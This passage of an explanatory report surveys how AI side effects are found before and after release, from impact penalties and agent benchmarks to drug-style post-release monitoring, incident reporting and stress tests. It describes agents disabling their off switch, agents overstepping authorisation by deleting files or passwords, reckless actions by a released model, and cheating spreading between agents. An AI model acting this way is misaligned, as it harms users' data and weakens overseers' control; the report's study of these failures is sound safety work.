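The formula counts increases in ability as well as decreases, to discourage the robot from blocking its off switch. If someone is about to switch the robot off, doing nothing leaves it unable to achieve any goal. Blocking the switch would increase all its abilities compared with doing nothing, so a penalty on decreases alone would be zero. Counting increases too gives blocking the switch a large penalty.

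Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. The full version got the best outcome in all five, compared with two for an ordinary agent and three for an earlier method that penalised only lost options. The other goals were chosen at random, and five were enough in one of the worlds. But a simpler version that did not plan ahead still disabled its off switch.

The method is hard to apply to a language model that works on the open internet, because someone would have to calculate how each action affects the agent's ability to achieve many other goals. Another problem is that the method measures changes in the agent's abilities, which may have little to do with harm to people. For example, a user could die after getting bad medical advice from a chatbot without any change in the chatbot's abilities.

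For language-model agents, developers now rely mainly on training, permission requests, automatic monitors and behavioral tests. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the older idea by replacing the *Q* values with ratings from weaker models or simple checks. The system becomes more cautious after a harmful action and less cautious after a safe one, so it needs evidence of harm soon after each action.

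### Agents that finish the job and do damage

Newer tests give an agent an ordinary task and check for damage afterwards. In one task from *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another and can run repeatedly without adding them twice. The agent solves this by emptying the first file, which does what the user asked but destroys the original.

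The benchmark contains 150 such tasks, each with one automatic check for success and another for a particular kind of harm.

| Model | Finished the task | Finished it with harm | Finished it without harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |

These rates are far higher than a user should expect in everyday work, because Chen and colleagues had AI models reword ordinary tasks until a weaker agent succeeded and did harm. They then chose 150 of the resulting 1,046 tasks. The results show that stronger models often repeat the weaker ones' mistakes. Human reviewers also rejected 4 of 25 sampled tasks, for reasons that could include an unrealistic request or a faulty check for harm.

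*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents do more than the user authorised, using 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that holds some rubbish and the only copy of a company's passwords. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, which asks before continuing, and in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code. A developer that tested only the model could therefore miss most of the problem, or blame the model for a fault in the product.

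The wording of a test can also affect whether it reveals side effects. In 76 pairs of scenarios, another model running in Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to do, but it overstepped 17.1% of the time when Qu and colleagues removed that passage. The difference shrank to 2.6 percentage points in the larger and more varied set. Testers who state the limits clearly may hide the problem, though the same result could be a reason for users to state them.

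An agent can't always tell from a command what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes 11 tasks in which a routine command has the hidden effect of deleting or overwriting files. None of the four agents tested reliably prevented the damage, and Gemini failed nine of the 11 tasks. The paper proposes a file system that holds changes back until the user has reviewed them, so that the agent or the user can undo them. This protects people from side effects that no tester predicted, as long as the damage is to files and somebody reads the list of changes.

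Developers also run tests of this kind. OpenAI built one after the Hugging Face break-in, when its agents had already shown that it was needed. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but if there were 300 runs, for example, the rule of three means Astra's true rate could still be as high as 1%.

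A test based on real work is more likely to reveal unexpected behavior than one built around a known failure. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI simulated Astra's deployment on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Astra produced about half as many serious warnings of misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. But a company's internal tasks are a poor guide to how a model will behave in a hospital or a government office.

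A developer may find a side effect and still not remove it before release. In June 2026, Anthropic acknowledged in the document it published with Claude Mythos 5 that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions.

### Trials that last for weeks

Some side effects are changes in people, so researchers have to study people to find them. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a randomised trial in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

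In the trial, participants who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But they chose how much to use it, and lonely people may have chosen to use it more. The trial could test the effects of voices and topics, which were mostly small and varied with use. It had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier overall.

In a later trial with 3,532 people, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues directly varied how strongly the AI tried to form a relationship with them. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less but showed more signs of attachment to them. A short test would have measured the enjoyment but missed the growing attachment.

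Trials of this size can detect common changes in mood or habits, but not rare deaths. Suppose that 981 people had spent four weeks with the medical chatbot that causes one extra death a year for every 5,000 users. The expected number of extra deaths would be

981 × 1/5,000 × 4/52 ≈ 0.015

Suppose a chatbot raises its users' risk of dying in a given year from 1% to 1.02%. Researchers could not distinguish the extra deaths from the others. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, they would need to follow, for a year, about four million people who use the chatbot and four million who don't. No developer will run a trial that large before releasing a model.

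A smaller trial could look for an earlier step on the path to harm. For example, researchers could ask people with symptoms whether they planned to see a doctor after using the chatbot. About 1,600 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a drop from 50% to 45%. Any estimate of how many deaths the delays would cause would be uncertain, but the developer would have a warning before release. This approach works only if someone already suspects that the chatbot might be too reassuring.

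### Many copies and whole systems

Simulations can show what happens when many agents interact, as in the November 2026 experiments where cheating spread from one agent to others. Testers can vary the number of agents, what they can see and who is in charge, which would be difficult in a real company. But AI agents that stand in for people may not behave as people do. In Ezaki and colleagues' traffic experiment, agents and people made very different choices when warned about crowding.

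Developers could test for some correlated failures without a simulation. Suppose two hospital systems are tested on the same 1,000 cases and each gets 10 wrong. If their errors were independent, they would share 0.1 mistakes on average. If they shared eight, one system would be a poor backup for the other, even though each was 99% accurate. This test requires few resources, but it finds only shared errors that appear in the chosen cases.

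For risks that arise from feedback and interactions, Chin suggests System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed with colleagues at MIT. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even if every component works. Analysts first decide which losses to prevent and identify the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who controls what and what information each controller receives. Finally, they ask how each decision could be unsafe and why someone might make that unsafe decision.

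Suppose many hospitals use one developer's model to decide which patients to treat first. The developer decides when to withdraw a faulty version.

| How the decision could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The developer doesn't make it | No hospital reports the errors, so the faulty version stays in use |
| Making it causes harm | The hospitals no longer have staff who can work without the model |
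| The timing is wrong | The developer withdraws the model before the hospitals can switch to a backup |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The developer restores the model before anyone has checked the repair |

The analysis could find all of these problems before release, even if no one knows in advance what the fault will be, whereas a test of the model's accuracy would find none of them.

STPA doesn't estimate how likely each problem is, and the analysts can easily leave out an important part of the system. They also need to know where people will use the model. A company that sells software to hospitals can find this out, but the developer of a general chatbot can't diagram everything that hundreds of millions of people will do with it. For gradual disempowerment, it isn't even clear who would control what. The method is most useful for specific systems such as the hospital software,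 where it might lead the developer to check that each hospital can still work without the model and to set up a way for nurses to report errors.

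## How can side effects be found after release?

Medicine has the most experience with harms that appear only after release. Companies usually test a new drug on a few thousand people before a regulator approves it. If 3,000 people take it and none has a certain reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, by the rule of three, which would mean 10,000 cases among ten million patients. Regulators therefore expect to discover some rare harms only after approval. They collect reports, look for suspicious patterns, study whether the drug caused the harm, and warn doctors or withdraw the drug if it did.

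### From a report to a withdrawal

In August 1998, American regulators approved RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in babies. In trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated babies had developed a dangerous bowel blockage, too few to rule out chance. By July 1999, a national database had received 15 reports of the blockage, and health officials told doctors to stop using the vaccine while they investigated. Early results confirmed the danger, and the manufacturer withdrew RotaShield that October. The finished study compared 429 affected babies with about 1,800 others and found that the risk was more than 20 times higher in the two weeks after the first dose. Even so, the vaccine caused only about one extra case for every 10,000 babies vaccinated.

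The side effect of the painkiller Vioxx, approved in 1999, took much longer to find. The drug caused heart attacks, which are common among the older people who often took it, so doctors had little reason to suspect it. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a randomised trial showed the danger. By one estimate, it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

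Reports are best at revealing side effects when the harm is unusual and follows soon after the cause. If a chatbot convinces someone that they are a prophet, their family may well blame the chatbot. A medical chatbot that is slightly too reassuring is more like the painkiller Vioxx, because each death it caused would look like ordinary bad luck.

### A ratio of six

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to process about six million adverse event reports a year, according to Practical Neurology. In March 2026 it began moving them into a single system (RAPS, *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems*). To find patterns in so many reports, researchers use measures such as the proportional reporting ratio, which compares the share of one drug's reports that mention a given problem with the share for all other drugs.

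The same calculation would work for AI. Suppose that a public database holds 1,000 reports about one model, 30 of which mention delusions, and 10,000 reports about other models, 50 of which do. The ratio is

(30 / 1,000) / (50 / 10,000) = 3% / 0.5% = 6

*Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs*, a study of skin reactions, uses typical criteria for a signal: a ratio of at least 2, at least three cases, a 95% interval entirely above 1, and a chi-squared statistic (a measure of how poorly chance explains the difference) of at least 4. The example easily meets all four, with an interval of 3.8 to 9.4 and a chi-squared of about 79.

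But a signal is only a reason to investigate. As *Disproportionality Analysis of the Five Most Widespread Neurological Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines* explains, a database of reports doesn't show how many people were exposed, so nobody can use it to calculate the real risk. The suspicious model might even be the safer one:

| | Suspicious model | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 50 million |
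| All reports | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Reports of delusions | 30 | 50 |
| Reports of delusions per million users | 0.3 | 1 |

Here the ratio is high only because people rarely complain about anything else the model does. News stories about one chatbot can also prompt more reports about it, and people who are already unwell may prefer that chatbot. The ratio can also fail to reveal a real side effect, because it will be about 1 if every model causes delusions equally often.

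### How AI differs from a drug

A developer can change a chatbot overnight, whereas a pill has the same ingredients from one year to the next. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o was in use for only a few days, and a user who reports a problem with "ChatGPT" could mean any of several versions. Exposure is also harder to establish. Pharmacies record who received a drug, but someone might use three chatbots in a day and also talk to an airline's assistant without knowing which model runs it.

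Drug researchers can usually compare people who took a drug with similar people who didn't, but with AI, as with lead, there may be no unaffected group left. Monitoring of AI is patchy even in medicine, where regulators are used to requiring it. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review that found post-release monitoring plans for only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA.

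AI developers have one large advantage over drug companies. They often have a record of everything their chatbots wrote, whereas a drug company can't watch what a pill does in someone's body.

### Studying conversations without reading them

Anthropic built Clio to learn from those records while protecting users' privacy (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio then groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. Clio discards groups with too few people or conversations, and a final check removes descriptions that reveal anything private. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the correct categories with 94% accuracy.

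Clio complements tests before release because analysts don't have to know in advance what they are looking for. When Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer in October 2024, staff used Clio to look for problems they hadn't predicted. But Clio finds patterns across many conversations, so it can miss a single disastrous one. It also can't track what happens to people after a conversation, so it might show that Claude often tells people with chest pain not to worry, but not how many of them later died.

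Anthropic holds the data, so outsiders depend on its cooperation. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations, using the same tool, now called Anthropic Insights. The groups received only totals and descriptions, but they could publish findings that embarrassed the company. The study by METR, an AI evaluator, covered conversations from before and after the release of a new Claude model, so METR could compare the two.

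Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that using Claude to analyze conversations can exaggerate harm. If a researcher asks Claude what went wrong in each conversation, it will find something wrong in all of them, so the question needs a "nothing notable" option.

The pilot left out business customers, whose use matters most for correlated failures. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) announced a system that looks for misuse while keeping business customers' data in storage they control. This protects their secrets, but it could also mean that nobody has the records needed to notice the same fault occurring at twenty hospitals.

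### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can give a new version to a random half of its users and leave the others on the old one for a while. Because users are assigned at random, a clear difference between the groups is probably due to the update.

Monitoring after release could solve the sample size problem that makes rare harms hard to find in trials. Detecting the medical chatbot's extra deaths would take millions of people, and a service with 500 million users already has them. But the developer has no record of which users died, so it would have to connect accounts to health records or settle for an earlier sign, such as whether people with symptoms said they would see a doctor.

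The developer holds the results of a staged release and decides what to measure. If it measures only user satisfaction, a harmful version can look like an improvement. Comparing users of the old and new versions also misses any harm that both versions do equally, and any harm that spreads beyond the new version's users. For example, if the new version puts illustrators out of work, those who still have the old version lose their jobs too. Releasing a product in one region before another gives a less reliable comparison, but it could reveal effects on a local job market.

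### Incident reports

Governments can also require companies to report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act requires this of developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and its definition of a serious incident includes a death that an AI system caused only indirectly. The EU's code of practice allows two days for an initial report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for one on a death. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours.

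California's list of reportable incidents is much narrower than the EU's. It includes a loss of control that injures someone, but not a death that follows bad medical advice. The EU's reporting duty could cover such a death if somebody traced it to the chatbot, but that is unlikely in the slow case.

Regulators hold developers' incident reports, and the public may see only summaries. The reports cover what a developer has noticed and recognised as an incident. Matias and Zhang point out that the developer of an open model often can't observe incidents, because other people run the model on their own computers. They want reports from every company involved in deploying a system, and common standards for what a report contains. They also argue that New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and that making reports less burdensome to file would help.

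*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) favours a system that takes reports from users as well as developers. This would let a nurse report that a hospital's software had twice missed the same symptom, even if the hospital had told nobody. With enough reports, researchers could start calculating reporting ratios for AI.

### Counting what agents can do

Some evidence is already public. AI agents act through tools, small programs that do things such as read a calendar or send a payment. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) searched public software sites and found 177,436 tools that use the most common standard for connecting them to agents.

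| | Early figure | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools | About 4,900 (January 2025) | About 177,000 |
| Share of downloads that were for tools that act, not just read or analyse | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| Packages of tools that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |

Anyone can repeat this count without a company's permission, and it can give early warning. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI offered their own.

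The count measures what agents could do rather than what they did. A download may never lead to any use, and the study couldn't see the private tools that companies build. By February 2026, half of the downloads were for general-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser. An agent can use a browser to buy a train ticket or to empty a bank account, and the download figures would be the same in either case. Stein expects the method to become less informative if such tools keep spreading, and useless if agents start building their own tools as they need them.

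### Tests for a whole society

Conversations and incident reports reveal little about whether a country could still function if its AI systems failed. Bank regulators answer a similar question with stress tests, in which they invent a severe recession and make each bank calculate whether it would survive. The American test of 2009 found that ten of the 19 large banks tested needed a total of about $75 billion more capital. Regulators could add a scenario to these tests in which a widely used AI model fails for a week.

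A stress test reveals only the weaknesses that its scenario exposes. Ireland's two largest banks passed a European test in July 2010, but four months later the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. Testing each bank separately can also miss the damage banks do to each other when they all sell at once, as the pension funds' trading agents did.

Environmental impact assessment starts before a project is approved. A US government agency considering a dam, for example, usually has to describe the area, predict the dam's effects, consider alternatives and let the public comment. An AI version could record how many staff can do a job by hand before an office automates it, since that baseline would be hard to reconstruct later. But the largest assessments have taken more than four years on average, far longer than a model stays current. The law also doesn't require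 an agency to choose the least harmful option, and officials often don't check whether their predictions came true.

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) suggests copying an exercise from terrorism insurance. Each year the US Treasury describes an imaginary attack, and insurers must estimate what it would cost them and the government. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia while hackers disable a large cloud provider. Smaller insurers are exempt, and at least 90% of the others respond. The whole insurance programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

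Carpenter and colleagues want insurers to do the same for imaginary AI disasters. They argue that insurers have the staff and models to estimate what a scenario would cost, and that doing so would restrain wild speculation. Insurers wouldn't have to sell cover for the disaster. This matters because, as *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports, Anthropic warned in the filing for its share sale that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can pay.

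The proposal would work well for a sudden correlated failure, such as a faulty model that stops payments across a country. It would work much less well for gradual harm, because insurers price losses that somebody can claim for, and nobody is insured against their vote slowly becoming less important. Insurers may also have less incentive to judge the risk accurately than they do for terrorism, since those that cover terrorist attacks can lose money if they misjudge the danger, while an insurer that excludes AI from its policies loses nothing by guessing badly.

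### What a working system needs

To stop harm, a monitoring system needs a baseline to compare its data with, an indicator that somebody measures regularly, and a threshold that triggers action. Officials should set the threshold before the figures come in, because afterwards anyone who would lose money can argue that the figures aren't high enough to justify action. A specific body must be responsible for watching the indicator and have the power to act.

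Suppose that 20 banks use AI to check payments for fraud, and four of them use the same model. If those four banks handle 60% of the country's payments, a failure of that model could hold up most payments, even though only 20% of the banks use it. The thresholds below are only illustrations.

| Requirement | For a shared model in banking |
|---|---|
| Baseline | How many payments each bank could check without AI before it adopted the model |
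| Indicator | Share of payments, by value, that depends on one model, and the share each bank can still process in a drill with the model switched off |
| Threshold | More than 30% of payments depend on one model, or a bank processes less than 90% of its normal volume in the drill |
| Accountable body | The central bank |
| Power to act | Order banks to keep trained staff or a different backup model, and limit further use of the shared one until they do |

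Banks would have to disclose which model each product uses, since two suppliers may rely on the same one. A backup model also needs testing for errors it shares with the main model, or it may fail on the same payments.

In Britain, a 2023 law already lets the Treasury designate outside suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, and regulators can then set rules for them. Stein, who carried out the study of agent tools as part of a project with the Bank of England, suggests tracking agents' share of all transactions and how closely their actions are correlated.

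Gradual loss of human influence is much harder to fit into such a table. Labour's share of income could serve as an indicator. The American government, for example, could agree to act if that share fell from its usual 60% or so to below 50%. But globalisation or weaker unions could also lower the share. It isn't clear which body would be responsible for acting, and a government that no longer needed people's work might have little desire to respond.

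### Cost, privacy and false alarms

The computing is fairly cheap. A Clio run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so covering 100 million conversations a day at that rate would cost about $18 million a year. People are the larger expense. Anthropic found its pilot with outside researchers slow and resource-intensive, partly because staff reviewed every result. A small company couldn't easily afford that, so it makes sense to demand more from companies whose systems more people depend on.

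Privacy is a more serious objection. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio and recovered private medical details from up to 65% of a set of artificial conversations. An outside team hired by Anthropic had failed to identify any users in the pilot's results, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that this audit did not rule out their kind of attack. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort. Studies that could find slow deaths would need even more sensitive data, because they would have to combine conversations with medical records. Independent researchers working in a secure facility, with users' consent, would be a better choice to run those studies than an AI company.

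Monitoring also produces false alarms. Suppose a regulator checks 10,000 combinations of model and complaint each month, and 20 of them reflect real harm. If its method catches 80% of the real ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will raise about 116 alarms, only 16 of them real. Raising the threshold for an alarm would reduce false alarms but delay the detection of real harm. If a chatbot were causing 100,000 deaths a year, more than 8,000 people would die during each month of delay. A sensible regulator would therefore investigate on weak evidence but require much stronger evidence before permanently withdrawing a model.

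Withdrawing a product can do harm even when the warning about it was correct. When the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield was withdrawn in 1999, the virus was killing roughly half a million children a year, nearly all in poor countries, and replacement vaccines did not arrive until 2006. In those countries, RotaShield would probably have saved far more babies than it harmed. A regulator deciding whether to withdraw a medical chatbot would likewise have to consider people who have no doctor to ask instead.
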